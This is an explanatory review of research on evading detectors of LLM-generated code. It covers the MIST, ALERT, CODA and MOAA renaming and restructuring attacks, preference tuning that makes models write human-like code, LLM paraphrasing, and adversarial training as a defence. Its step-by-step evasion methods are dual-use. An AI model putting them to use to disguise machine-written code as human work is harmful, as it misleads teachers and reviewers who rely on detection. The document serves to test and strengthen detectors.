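ISᵢ = *M*(*x*) − *M*(*xᵢ*)

Here *M*(*x*) is the detector's score for the correct class on the original code, *xᵢ* is the code with identifier *i* hidden, and ISᵢ is that identifier's importance score. MIST then picks an identifier to rename, with probability

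*P*(*i*) = ISᵢ / (IS₁ + IS₂ + … + ISₙ)

Suppose a function containing the names `total`, `prices` and `k` has a score of 0.99. Hiding `total` lowers the score to 0.59, hiding `prices` lowers it to 0.91, and hiding `k` lowers it to 0.97. The importance scores are 0.40, 0.08 and 0.02, which add up to 0.50, so MIST would choose `total` 80% of the time, `prices` 16% and `k` 4%.

If hiding a name raises the detector's score, the formula gives that name a negative importance score and therefore a negative probability, so an implementation needs an extra rule, such as treating negative values as zero. When a detector starts at 99.99%, the ranking may also depend on tiny differences, because hiding any one name may hardly change the detector's score.

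To find a new name, MIST hides the old one and uses CodeT5, a model pretrained on code, to fill the gap. CodeT5 generates 40 candidates that suit the surrounding code. MIST picks one at random, and picks again if the name is illegal in the programming language or already in use.

MIST can also change the code's structure. It converts `for` loops to `while` loops and vice versa, rearranges branches, replaces `j--` with `j = j - 1` and `x += y` with `x = x + y`, and moves constants into variables. It never adds unused code, because the researchers wanted the result to look natural.

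How often MIST applies each structural rule depends on how common the two forms covered by the rule are in the class it is imitating. The researchers counted both forms in HMCorp for each language and class. If human Java code contained 1,800 `for` loops and 200 `while` loops (invented numbers), 10% of the loops would be `while` loops, so MIST would convert each `for` loop in a piece of LLM-written Java to a `while` loop with a probability of 10%. For a human sample, it uses the LLM frequencies instead. Repeated edits gradually make the mix of structures resemble that of the other class.

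A genetic algorithm combines these edits. It keeps a population of candidate versions, alters and recombines them, and retains the best. MIST judges each candidate *x′* by three numbers, all of which should be small:

*f*₁ = *M*(*x′*)

*f*₂ = Σᵢ (1 − cos(*vᵢ*, *vᵢ′*))

*f*₃ = edit distance between *x* and *x′*

The first is the detector's score for the correct class after the edits. The attack succeeds once this falls below 0.5. The second measures how much the names have changed in meaning. *vᵢ* and *vᵢ′* are lists of numbers that represent the old and new names, and their cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction, so an unchanged name adds nothing to the sum. The third counts the characters that the edits changed.

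The search runs in this order:

1. MIST makes 30 edited versions of the original. Each edit has an even chance of being a renaming or a structural change.
2. It picks random pairs of versions and swaps some of their renamings. If one version renamed three variables to `a1`, `a2` and `a3` and the other to `b1`, `b2` and `b3`, their offspring might have `a1`, `a2`, `b3` and `b1`, `b2`, `a3`.
3. It edits each of the offspring once more.
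4. It keeps the best 30 of the old and new versions together, then returns to step 2. The limit is five rounds for every distinct identifier in the code.

Choosing the best 30 is hard with three objectives, because a version that fools the detector may need more editing. MIST uses NSGA-II, which ranks versions highest if no other version beats them outright. Suppose version A has values of 0.30, 0.2 and 12, version B has 0.45, 0.1 and 5, and version C has 0.50, 0.3 and 14. A and B are both kept, since A has the lower score and B has the smaller edits. C is worse than both on all three objectives, so it ranks below them.

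None of the three objectives checks that the program still works. Yin and colleagues assume that their rules guarantee this, but the XOR function from the start of this section is a counterexample. MIST's rule for compound assignments would change its line `result[j] ^= current[j]`, where both arrays hold bytes, to `result[j] = result[j] ^ current[j]`. This does not compile, because in Java the XOR of two bytes is a larger type of integer, which can't be stored in a byte without an explicit conversion. The paper also doesn't describe a rule limiting renaming to local variables. Renaming `size` in `this.size` would break the function, because that name is defined elsewhere in the program. Yin and colleagues required only that the original samples parse, so an unknown share of MIST's successes may be broken programs.

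### MIST against three other attacks

Yin and colleagues compared MIST with three earlier attacks on code models. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) describes ALERT, which renames only local variables. It generates replacement names with CodeBERT or a similar encoder and keeps those closest in meaning to the original, so `buffer` might become `queue`. ALERT starts with the most important variable, gives it whichever new name lowers the model's score most, then moves on to the next. If the model's prediction still hasn't changed after the last variable, ALERT tries a genetic search.

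Yang and colleagues designed ALERT to choose natural names because an older attack, MHM, chose names almost at random. In one of their examples, MHM changed `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. People who rated the naturalness of the edited code from 1 to 5 gave ALERT's results an average of 3.95 and MHM's 2.18. Unnatural names matter in practice because reviewers notice them. Yang and colleagues cite a finding that reviewers rejected 21.7% of patches to Eclipse and Mozilla for bad names or broken coding conventions.

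*Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, 2023) describes CODA, which looks for samples that resemble the target but are classified differently. It uses the differences between those samples and the target to decide what to change. It tries structural edits first, then renames identifiers in the most promising result.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2024) present the third attack, MOAA, in *Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization for Contextual Adversarial Example Generation*. MIST reuses much of MOAA's method, including CodeT5 to suggest names and NSGA-II to choose between candidates. The main difference is that MOAA makes no structural edits.

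Yin and colleagues applied all four attacks to HMCorp's test samples and tested them against CodeGPTSensor and a version of GPTSniffer retrained on HMCorp. The table shows the percentage of correct classifications that each attack reversed.

| Attack | GPTSniffer, Java | CodeGPTSensor, Java | GPTSniffer, Python | CodeGPTSensor, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT | 18.0% | 20.6% | 6.6% | 6.2% |
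| CODA | 30.6% | 29.4% | 7.6% | 6.8% |
| MOAA | 59.9% | 49.6% | 52.0% | 53.6% |
| MIST | 48.4% | 53.8% | 74.1% | 60.2% |

On Python, the ALERT and CODA attacks left about 93% of both detectors' correct verdicts unchanged, but MOAA and MIST reversed more than half. Testing with only ALERT and CODA would therefore have made both detectors look robust.

MIST was the most successful attack in three of the four comparisons. The exception was GPTSniffer on Java, where MOAA succeeded on 59.9% of samples and MIST on 48.4%. On Java, GPTSniffer withstood MIST better than CodeGPTSensor did but withstood MOAA less well, so which detector looks more robust depends on the attack. Judging each detector by its worst result across several attacks is safer.

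Accuracy on unedited code is a poor guide to how well a detector withstands edits, as it was for the clone detectors that Xu, Deng and colleagues tested. CodeGPTSensor was the more accurate of the two detectors on unedited Java code, at 0.967 against 0.950, but MIST changed more of its predictions.

The next table shows how much work the successful attacks on CodeGPTSensor took. Each figure is an average.

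| Attack and language | Queries to first success | Identifiers changed | Edit distance in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALERT, Java | 184 | 62.6% | 39 |
| CODA, Java | 348 | 88.6% | 95 |
| MOAA, Java | 195 | 26.2% | 132 |
| MIST, Java | 59 | 9.3% | 95 |
| ALERT, Python | 167 | 50.9% | 31 |
| CODA, Python | 342 | 76.6% | 62 |
| MOAA, Python | 42 | 9.0% | 279 |
| MIST, Python | 49 | 6.1% | 144 |

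MIST needed about 59 queries per successful attack on Java and 49 on Python. Its first population contains 30 versions, so if each takes one query, a typical success came within the first round or two of the genetic search. A limit of 100 queries per program would probably have stopped few of these attacks. MOAA needed fewer queries than MIST on Python, particularly against GPTSniffer, where it averaged 15.

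ALERT changed more than half of the identifiers in its successful attacks and still failed on most samples, probably because it replaced names with near-synonyms. If a descriptive name reveals that an LLM wrote the code, a near-synonym will often reveal it too. The published semantic distances support this explanation. Dividing each attack's total distance by the share of names it changed suggests that MOAA's new names were five to seven times as far from the originals as ALERT's were, assuming that the two attacks succeeded on functions with similar numbers of identifiers. A rule meant to keep edits realistic can therefore make the test too easy, because people who rename variables to suit themselves don't restrict themselves to synonyms.

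Some of the edits may be less subtle than the low identifier change rates suggest. MOAA changed only 9% of the identifiers in Python functions, but it changed 279 characters. HMCorp's Python functions average 8 lines when ChatGPT wrote them and 14 when people did, so renaming one or two variables should change far fewer characters. Either MOAA inserted very long names or it succeeded mainly on unusually long functions. Yang and colleagues note that the tokeniser splits a very long name into many pieces, which can change CodeBERT's output considerably, and that no developer would accept the result. Yin and colleagues don't report asking anyone to rate how natural MIST's edits look, so it is unclear how many a teacher would notice.

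The comparison also favors MIST, because its designers ran all four attacks. They adapted the published programs for the other three and mostly left them on default settings. In Zhou and colleagues' results, the gap between two attacks varied greatly with the target. Against defect-detection models built on the GraphCodeBERT encoder, MOAA succeeded on 92.7% of samples and ALERT on 70.5%, but with CodeBERT the rates were 52.6% and 51.6%. ALERT did slightly better than MOAA against clone detection with CodeBERT.

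Yin and colleagues also did not test random edits, so it is hard to say how many of the reversed verdicts were due to MIST's search and how many any renaming would have caused. A student who renames variables without seeing the detector's score would presumably reverse fewer verdicts than MIST did.

### Missed LLM code in Java, false alarms in Python

Yin and colleagues also used MIST to make an edited version of HMCorp's test set. They tested the original CodeGPTSensor on it before training a hardened version, CodeGPTSensor+.

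| Test set | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, original | 0.967 | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.995 |
| Java, edited | 0.325 | 0.065 | 0.785 | 0.822 |
| Python, original | 0.992 | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.999 |
| Python, edited | 0.260 | 0.694 | 0.293 | 0.140 |

The paper doesn't give false positive rates. The ones mentioned earlier, about 4% for Java and nearly 100% for Python, are a derivation from its accuracy *A*, recall *R* and precision *P*, which works as follows. Let *p* be the share of LLM code in the edited test set. The LLM samples that the detector missed make up *p*(1 − *R*) of the set. The LLM samples that it caught make up *pR*, and a precision of *P* means that each of these comes with (1 − *P*)/*P* wrongly flagged human samples. The two kinds of error must add up to 1 − *A*:

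1 − *A* = *p*(1 − *R*) + *pR*(1 − *P*)/*P*

For Java, this becomes 0.675 = *p*(0.935 + 0.018), so *p* is about 0.71. For Python, it becomes 0.740 = *p*(0.306 + 1.675), so *p* is about 0.37. The rest follows by multiplication, here for every 1,000 edited samples:

| Derived result | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| LLM code, flagged | 46 | 259 |
| LLM code, missed | 662 | 114 |
| Human code, wrongly flagged | 13 | 626 |
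| Human code, passed | 279 | 1 |

In Java, about 98% of the errors were LLM functions that the detector missed. In Python, it flagged about 99.9% of the human functions as LLM-generated, give or take a few tenths of a percentage point because the published figures are rounded. Someone relying on the detector would therefore mostly miss edited LLM code in Java and mostly accuse human programmers wrongly in Python.

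The uneven mix of classes distorts the overall accuracies. With equal numbers of human and LLM samples, the same error rates would give an accuracy of about 0.51 on Java and 0.35 on Python. These figures are more consistent with the attack success rates, so the error rates for each class are probably about right, even though the overall accuracies exaggerate the Java result in particular.

The 99.9% false alarm rate came from MIST searching for edits that would get human code flagged. An honest student has no reason to do this, so a Python teacher should not expect a rate that high. But ordinary tidying might also make human code more likely to be flagged. CodeT5 proposes names that fit their context, so it would tend to replace a person's abbreviations with the conventional names that ChatGPT tends to use. That could explain the Python result, but it doesn't explain the opposite result for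 Java.

The AUCs show that a new threshold might help with Java but not with Python. On edited Java, a randomly chosen LLM sample still scored higher than a randomly chosen human one 82% of the time, even though most LLM scores had fallen below 0.5. A lower threshold would therefore catch some of the missed code but also cause more false alarms. On edited Python, the human sample had the higher score 86% of the time, so any threshold that caught most of the LLM code would flag even more of the human code. Reversing every verdict would work on this test set but would misclassify most unedited code.

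### Newer models and larger edits

All these results come from two programming languages and one LLM, the version of GPT-3.5 available through the ChatGPT API in April 2023. Yin and colleagues recommend testing again as new models appear. No study from 2026 seems to have repeated the MIST tests on code from newer models, and *LLMSniffer*, published in April 2026, still lists deliberate paraphrasing and obfuscation as an open question.

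GPT-3.5's code may be unusually easy to detect. *From Observation to Explanation* (2026) compares detection of Python functions and classes from four LLMs and calls GPT-3.5's code "anomalously detectable". Its AUCs include 0.80 and 0.86 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, but only 0.71 and 0.76 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

Code detectors are often tested on outdated code. *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* (2026) points out that researchers usually test on a fixed set of LLMs, which leaves the detectors' robustness to newer ones unclear. Its own experiment has the same limitation. Recent models such as Claude Sonnet 5 judge who wrote a program, but the LLM-written programs come from older tools, including StarCoder, Code Llama and the original ChatGPT.

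The closest recent work on renaming is probably the contest entry by Chauhan and Nur. They trained their detector on each program with and without its identifiers, and penalised it for giving the two versions different scores. This should make the detector less sensitive to names. But they tested it on unfamiliar languages and domains, which doesn't measure how accurate it would be if someone searched for edits that fool it.

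MIST also leaves out some of the most natural ways to rework a program, such as splitting a function in two or bringing in an outside library, both of which Yin and colleagues mention. CodeGPTSensor classifies one function at a time, so splitting a function would give it two shorter samples with less evidence in each, one of them named by the person editing the code. Replacing ten lines with a library call could remove most of the evidence. Programmers routinely make both changes when they clean up code, and they can do so without access to a detector's score.

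## Testing against models told or trained to write like people

MIST edits existing programs. Someone can also instruct an LLM, or train it further, to write code that looks more human without later edits.

Training a model on human code changes its output distribution, which is the set of programs it might write for a task and the probability of each. Suppose a model asked to add up the even numbers in a list names the result `even_sum` 60% of the time and `s` 2% of the time. After training on human code, it might use `even_sum` 10% of the time and `s` 40%. When the new model writes a program with `s`, nobody has renamed a variable, so there is no earlier version of that program with the old name.

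Without an original program, a tester can't calculate an attack success rate or an edit distance, because there is no earlier verdict to reverse or text to compare. The tester can instead compare the detector's recall on the new code with its recall on the same model's ordinary code. The two sets contain different programs, so a fair comparison needs many samples of each. Differential execution also needs two versions of a program, so the tester can only check that each program does its task.

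Having the original program would also help an investigator. In *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* (2026), three LLMs paraphrased existing programs, and a method that compares short sequences taken from two programs could still detect the copies. A teacher could use such a comparison if a student had an LLM disguise a classmate's solution, but not if the LLM wrote the solution from scratch.

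### Instructions and preference tuning

DroidCollection contains two kinds of adversarial samples, in nearly equal numbers. For the first, Orel and colleagues prompted models in various ways to write code as a person would, relying on what the models had already learned about human code. This requires no further training, so any student with access to a chatbot could try it.

For the second kind, they collected 157,000 pairs of answers, each with one human and one LLM answer to the same prompt. They trained models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families, with up to 9 billion parameters, to prefer the human answers, then had these models write new code. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, so training needs far fewer computing resources.

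Neither method uses the detector's score or any knowledge of how the detector works. Someone who could see its scores might therefore evade it more often than these results suggest.

The team put the new code through the same filters as the rest of the collection, which don't check whether a program solves its task. A model that has learned to imitate people may also imitate their mistakes, so some of the samples may not solve their tasks.

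### How preference tuning works

Orel and colleagues trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023. Developers normally use DPO to teach a model which of two answers people prefer. *SynthCoder* (2025), for example, applies it to a code-completion model. Orel and colleagues instead treated the human-written answer as the better one in every pair, whatever its quality.

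The loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(*y*₁)/π₀(*y*₁)) − log(π(*y*₂)/π₀(*y*₂))])

Here *y*₁ is the preferred answer, written by a person, and *y*₂ is the LLM's. π(*y*) is the probability that the model being trained would write *y* in response to the prompt, and π₀(*y*) is the same probability for a copy of the model frozen before training. σ is again the sigmoid function, and β is a constant that developers choose. *Teaching Your Models to Understand Code via Focal Preference Alignment* (2025) describes the aim as making the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely.

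Consider two invented answers to the task of adding up even numbers:

```python
def ev(a):                                     # human
    return sum(x for x in a if x % 2 == 0)

def calculate_even_sum(numbers):               # LLM
    """Return the sum of all even numbers in the list."""
    return sum(number for number in numbers if number % 2 == 0)
```

Before training, the model might assign a log-probability of −30 to the human answer and −12 to its own. The table shows both values during training, with β set to 0.1.

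| Stage | Human answer | LLM answer | Change in each | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −30 | −12 | 0 and 0 | 0.69 |
| Partway through | −26 | −15 | +4 and −3 | 0.40 |
| Later | −20 | −24 | +10 and −12 | 0.11 |

At the middle stage, the bracket in the formula is 4 − (−3) = 7, so the loss is −log σ(0.7), or 0.40. The loss has fallen by more than a third because DPO measures how far the model has moved from its starting point rather than how human its code has become. The model is still about 60,000 times (*e*¹¹) as likely to write the LLM answer as the human one. The human answer becomes more likely only at the last stage, by a factor of about 55.

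With a larger β, the loss falls close to zero after a smaller change in the model. *SynthCoder* used a β of 0.9, which would make the loss at the middle stage about 0.002, so further training on this pair would change the model little. Two models tuned on the same pairs with different values of β could therefore differ greatly in how human their code looks.

Across 157,000 pairs, training favours whatever the human answers have in common, such as shorter names or fewer explanations. The model applies these patterns to new tasks without needing to memorise any of the human answers.

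### Recall on human and adversarial code

Orel and colleagues tested five existing detectors and five they had trained on DroidCollection. The last column of the table shows the share of adversarial samples each detector flagged, divided by the share of human samples it flagged. A detector that flagged code at random would have a ratio of 1.

| Detector | Recall, human code | Recall, adversarial code | Ratio of flags |
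|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| CoDet-M4 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| M4 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 1.2 |
| GPTSniffer | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.84 | 0.48 | 3 |
| M4, fine-tuned | 0.91 | 0.67 | 7 |
| CoDet-M4, fine-tuned | 0.96 | 0.51 | 13 |
| DroidDetect-Base | 0.93 | 0.92 | 13 |
| GPTSniffer, fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.55 | 18 |
| DroidDetect-Large | 0.98 | 0.92 | 46 |

M4, a detector trained on prose, caught more adversarial code than any other existing detector, but only because it flagged most code of any kind. It flagged 73% of adversarial programs and 60% of human ones, which is little better than flagging two-thirds of all programs at random. Fine-tuning on DroidCollection lowered its adversarial recall to 67% but also cut the share of human programs it flagged to 9%, so it was much better at telling the two apart.

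*Code Detectors Have a Half-Life* reports a more extreme case. It tested the detectors GPTSniffer and DetectCodeGPT on 18 human solutions and the output of seven LLM tools. Both detectors labelled almost everything LLM-generated, so they would presumably also have had very high recall on LLM code written in a human style.

GPTZero had the opposite problem on DroidCollection. It flagged 47% of human samples and only 10% of adversarial ones, so in an even mix of the two, flagged code was more likely to be human-written. Because GPTZero charges for use, Orel and colleagues tested it on a subsample of 500 snippets for each combination of label and language and of label and domain. With 500 samples, the 10% figure would be within about 3 points of the true rate, so chance is unlikely to explain such a low recall.

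The age of the result is a bigger concern, because the test took place in 2025 and a vendor can change a commercial detector at any time. The accuracy and F1 figures in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, published in October 2026, imply that GPTZero flagged 15 of 18 human solutions and at least 16 of the 18 programs from each LLM tool. The two tests used different code, and the later one had no human-style samples. Still, finding out how GPTZero handles human-style code today would require a new test.

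The fine-tuned CoDet-M4 shows how little an ordinary test can reveal about this weakness. It rarely flagged human code, and its weighted F1 for telling human code from LLM code averaged 0.991 across languages, but it missed 49% of the adversarial samples. Adversarial code makes up 15% of the whole collection. If it had made up the same share of the ordinary test, those misses alone would have put the error rate above 7%, so that test must have contained few adversarial samples or none.

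### Does a small amount of adversarial data solve the problem?

Orel and colleagues write in their abstract that the problem can be "easily amended by training on a small amount of adversarial data." DroidDetect's recall of 0.92 is good evidence that a detector can learn to recognise the adversarial samples in this collection, but the evidence for the rest of the claim is weaker.

DroidCollection has about 159,000 adversarial samples, or three for every five samples of ordinary LLM code. The team did not train detectors on fewer adversarial samples to see how many are enough.

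It is also unclear how much of DroidDetect's advantage came from the adversarial data. The fine-tuned versions of M4, GPTSniffer and CoDet-M4 had a recall of only 0.51 to 0.67, and the paper doesn't say whether their training included adversarial samples. If it did, part of DroidDetect's lead must have come from its encoder, ModernBERT. If it didn't, which seems more likely given their three training labels (human, LLM-generated and mixed), DroidDetect differed from them in both its data and its encoder. Training ModernBERT twice, with and without the adversarial samples, would have separated the two effects.

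The most serious concern is that the test samples came from the same tuning procedure as the training samples. Preference tuning may remove some signs of LLM authorship and leave others, or add new ones, and all models tuned on the same pairs with the same method may end up with similar traces. A detector trained on such code could learn to recognise this particular tuning and then fail on a model tuned with different pairs.

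One result fits this explanation. When Orel and colleagues gave adversarial code its own class, DroidDetect-Large had a weighted F1 of 0.943 over four classes, only slightly below its 0.952 over three. It could usually tell adversarial code from both human code and ordinary LLM code, so the adversarial samples must have had recognisable features. When DroidDetect misclassified one of these samples, it was more likely to label it human than to put it in another LLM class, so the samples differed from ordinary LLM code.

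The table also combines the two kinds of adversarial sample. If the test set was half prompted and half tuned, DroidDetect's recall on each kind must have been at least 0.84, because it missed only 8% of the samples overall. But the fine-tuned CoDet-M4, with a recall of 0.51, could have caught about half of each kind, or nearly all of the prompted samples and almost none of the tuned ones. A teacher would want to know which, because far more students can write a prompt than can tune a model.

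A stronger test would use a kind of sample that the detector had not seen in training. The team could have trained a detector on prompted samples and tested it on tuned ones, or left every sample from the tuned Yi models out of training. They could also have tuned a model with another method, such as PPO or GRPO. The paper mentions these two forms of reinforcement learning as ways to train a model to evade detectors, but the team used only DPO.

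Later benchmarks don't fill this gap. AICD Bench follows DroidCollection's procedure for its adversarial class, and Orel and colleagues' best detector labelled 7.3% of that class as human. Skurla and colleagues describe the SemEval contest as heavily based on the same data.

### Code paraphrased by an LLM

Asking an LLM to paraphrase finished code falls between editing a program and changing how a model writes, because an original exists but the LLM may rewrite every line of it. *CodeMirage* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on paraphrased code in ten programming languages.

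The researchers began with 1,000 human-written files per language from a GitHub collection dating from May 2022, before coding assistants were in wide use. An LLM summarised each file, and ten LLMs then wrote new code from the summaries without seeing the originals. The models came from six companies and included GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and three reasoning models, among them DeepSeek-R1. The prompts gave the length of the human file so that length would not reveal the author. The researchers rejected any output that differed too much in length from the original or shared too much of its wording.

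Each LLM then paraphrased its own code, following instructions to change names, layout and structure but keep the behaviour the same. This produced about 100,000 generated files and 100,000 paraphrased ones. The paper doesn't mention running the programs, so some of the paraphrases may not work.

The researchers tested ten detectors in four ways:

| Test | LLM code in training | LLM code in the test |
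|---|---|---|
| Familiar | One LLM | New samples from the same LLM |
| Paraphrased | One LLM | Paraphrases by the same LLM |
| New model | One LLM | Samples from the nine other LLMs |
| New model, paraphrased | One LLM | Paraphrases by the nine other LLMs |

Switching to a new LLM usually lowered F1 more than paraphrasing did. Guo and colleagues say this is because a paraphrase by the same LLM still resembles that LLM's other code. The exceptions included zero-shot detectors such as Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two LLMs. These detectors rely on the probabilities of individual tokens, and a paraphrase changes many tokens at once.

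The hardest test combined paraphrasing with new LLMs. F1 averaged about 0.65 to 0.70 across detectors and languages. Each test set had equal numbers of human and LLM files, so a detector that flagged every file as LLM-written would have scored 0.67. The average includes some very weak detectors, and fine-tuned encoders did better than the others. In AICD Bench, Orel and colleagues interpret these results as showing that fine-tuned detectors, such as one built on CodeT5+, exceeded 0.80 even on unfamiliar LLMs and paraphrased code. They therefore suggest that CodeMirage may already be too easy.

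A detector with an F1 of 0.80 can still raise many false alarms. On an even mix of LLM and human files, a detector that flags 85% of the LLM files and 28% of the human ones scores 0.80. When Guo and colleagues limited false alarms to 1% of human files, recall was generally below 0.3. They concluded that the detectors were impractical wherever false alarms must be rare. The exact recall at this limit is uncertain because each language had only 300 human test files, so the limit allowed only three false alarms.

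### Why CodeMirage's scores look better than later ones

The best detectors scored above 0.80 on CodeMirage but below chance on AICD Bench's binary task. Part of the gap comes from how the two benchmarks calculate their scores. A detector that flags everything as LLM-generated scores 0.67 on CodeMirage but 0.18 on AICD Bench, which uses macro-F1 and has a smaller share of LLM code.

CodeMirage's training conditions were also more favourable. Guo and colleagues trained a separate version of each trainable detector for every combination of language and LLM, and tested it only on that language. They argue, reasonably, that software can easily identify a program's language and pass it to the right detector. But choosing a detector for an unfamiliar domain is harder. A change of domain caused most of the drop in detection performance on AICD Bench, and CodeMirage doesn't test one. Its human-written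 files for training and testing came from the same GitHub collection, so a threshold that suited one set probably suited the other.

CodeMirage's summaries listed the main functions, classes and variables in the human file, so the LLMs could reuse the names a person had chosen. This made detection somewhat harder, because detectors could rely less on descriptive function names, which were a strong clue to ChatGPT's code in HMCorp.

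### Newer generators

More capable models may be better at disguising code. In Guo and colleagues' tests, paraphrasing barely changed the scores for models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3, but lowered them more clearly for reasoning models such as o3-mini. The researchers suggest that reasoning models understand the code and the request better. The ten models differ in other ways too, so reasoning may not be the cause.

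The plagiarism test from July 2026 gives some support to the idea. ChatGPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, a coding model from OpenAI, produced the paraphrases that were hardest to match with their originals and the fewest that failed to compile. *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks* suggests that the model made larger changes than the other two without breaking the programs, but leaves testing that explanation to future work. An equivalent test for a detector of LLM code would give a current model the same tasks twice, once with ordinary instructions and once with instructions to write as a person would.

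## Hardening a detector and testing it again

Developers can harden a detector by training it on edited programs, or by removing names, comments and layout from its input so that changing them has no effect. Yin and colleagues trained CodeGPTSensor+, the hardened version of CodeGPTSensor, on edited programs.

### How CodeGPTSensor+ learned from edited code

Adversarial training means training a classifier further on adversarial examples with their correct labels. Yin and colleagues went through these steps:

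1. They trained CodeGPTSensor in the ordinary way on HMCorp.
2. They picked 10% of the training samples at random and ran MIST, their automated search for edits, on each one. The trained detector's scores guided the search.
3. If MIST reversed the verdict, they kept the first version that did so. If it failed, they kept the version that had lowered the score for the correct class the most.
4. They gave each edited sample the same label as its original, so an LLM's function with new variable names still counted as LLM-generated.
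5. They mixed original and edited samples in a ratio of 70 to 30.
6. They trained the detector on this mixture for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data, using the cross-entropy loss.

MIST produces edited samples equal in number to 10% of the training set, so a set of 100,000 would give 10,000. To make these 30% of the mixture, the researchers would have had to use only about 23,000 of the originals or repeat each edited sample about four times. They don't say which they did. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know, because repetition makes it easier for a network to memorise particular edits.

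The original samples are included to keep the detector accurate on ordinary code. *Vulnerable Code Search* (2026), a study of attacks on models that search for code matching a description, compared training on adversarial data alone with training on a mixture of original and adversarial data. The model trained only on adversarial data strongly resisted two prepared attacks. The mixture gave a better balance, with high search performance and some added resistance.

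### The min-max problem behind the procedure

In its ideal form, adversarial training solves this problem:

min over θ of the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over *x′* in *A*(*x*) of *L*(θ; *x′*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is a training sample, *y* is its label, and *A*(*x*) is the set of versions of *x* that the permitted edits can produce. *L* is the loss on one sample, and θ again stands for the adjustable numbers in the network. The inner part finds the edit that raises the loss most, and the outer part adjusts θ to reduce the loss on that edited version.

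CodeGPTSensor+ solves an easier problem:

min over θ of [ 0.7 × average of *L*(θ; *x*, *y*) + 0.3 × average of *L*(θ; *x\**, *y*) ]

Here *x\** is the edited version that MIST found by querying the detector before hardening. It stays the same while θ changes. After a few hundred training steps, that edit may no longer fool the detector and a different one may work, but MIST is not run again to find it. Running it after every step would take far too many queries, because a failed attack on a function with 10 identifiers takes about 1,500 (30 versions in each of 50 rounds).

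MIST also stops at the first version that reverses the verdict, so it can miss the edit that raises the loss most. The first version might lower the score for the correct class to 0.49, a loss of 0.71, when another would lower it to 0.0005, as in the bitmap example, a loss of 7.6. And MIST cannot produce many of the programs in *A*(*x*), because it never splits a function or imports a library.

### Results on edited and unedited code

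Yin and colleagues tested both detectors on HMCorp's original test set and on a version edited by MIST. The last column of the table is calculated from their accuracy, precision and recall, in the same way as the earlier false positive rates.

| Test code | Detector | Accuracy | LLM code missed | Human code flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, unedited | CodeGPTSensor | 0.967 | 2.4% | 4% |
| Java, unedited | CodeGPTSensor+ | 0.970 | 2.7% | 3% |
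| Python, unedited | CodeGPTSensor | 0.992 | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Python, unedited | CodeGPTSensor+ | 0.992 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Java, edited | CodeGPTSensor | 0.325 | 93.5% | 4% |
| Java, edited | CodeGPTSensor+ | 0.944 | 2.6% | 13% |
| Python, edited | CodeGPTSensor | 0.260 | 30.6% | nearly 100% |
| Python, edited | CodeGPTSensor+ | 0.969 | 2.1% | 4% |

Accuracy on edited code rose from 0.325 to 0.944 for Java and from 0.260 to 0.969 for Python, and hardly changed on unedited code. In Python, the hardened detector missed far fewer LLM functions and wrongly flagged far fewer human ones. In Java, it caught nearly all the LLM functions that the old detector had missed, but wrongly flagged about three times as many edited human functions.

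The increase in false alarms may come from the training data. The old detector's errors on edited Java were almost all missed LLM code, so MIST's successful attacks on the Java training set were probably also mostly LLM functions edited to look human-written. A detector trained on many such functions may learn to label human-written Java as LLM-generated. The increase is hard to see in the overall accuracy because only about 29% of the edited Java samples are human-written.

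Yin and colleagues report a 272.8% improvement in Python. This is a relative gain, since accuracy rose from 0.260 to 0.969, or 71 percentage points. Accuracy can't exceed 1, so no detector that started above 0.27 could have gained 272.8%. The large percentage mostly reflects how badly the old detector did. Labelling every sample in the same Python test as human would have scored about 0.63. The improvement is easier to interpret as a drop in the error rate on edited Python samples, from 74% to 3%.

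### Training on one attack and testing on another

Yin and colleagues also checked whether training against one attack protects a detector against others. They split the test set in half, ran ALERT, CODA, MOAA and MIST on the first half, and used each attack's output to train a separate copy of the detector. They then ran all four attacks on the second half and kept only the samples that fooled the original detector, so its accuracy on them was zero by design.

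Each copy usually did best against the attack it was trained on. The copies trained on ALERT or CODA were less accurate against MOAA and MIST. The copies trained on MIST did well against all four attacks. On MOAA's Python samples, for example, their accuracy was 0.993 for GPTSniffer and 0.961 for CodeGPTSensor.

The attacks' success rates help explain the gaps. ALERT reversed only 6% of CodeGPTSensor's correct verdicts on Python, so the detector would already have classified roughly 94% of ALERT's training examples correctly. About 60% of MIST's examples would have fooled it. The copy trained on ALERT's examples may have done worse because few of them were useful, rather than because renaming teaches a detector nothing about structural edits.

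MIST's good result against MOAA is also weaker evidence than it looks, because MIST reuses much of MOAA's method. A detector trained on MIST's names has therefore already been trained on names much like MOAA's. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment on other tasks. For vulnerability detection, training on the paper's own attack, Strike, gave the best protection across all the attacks tested, but for clone detection some models did best against the attack they had been trained on.

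### The edits were probably aimed at the old detector

Yin and colleagues appear to have tested both detectors on the same edited files, since the two detectors' results imply nearly the same share of LLM code. They don't state which detector they used to guide MIST when making the files. The original detector's AUC of 0.14 suggests that it was the target, since such a score would be strange for edits aimed at something else. In the comparison of four attacks, the edits were certainly chosen to fool the original detector.

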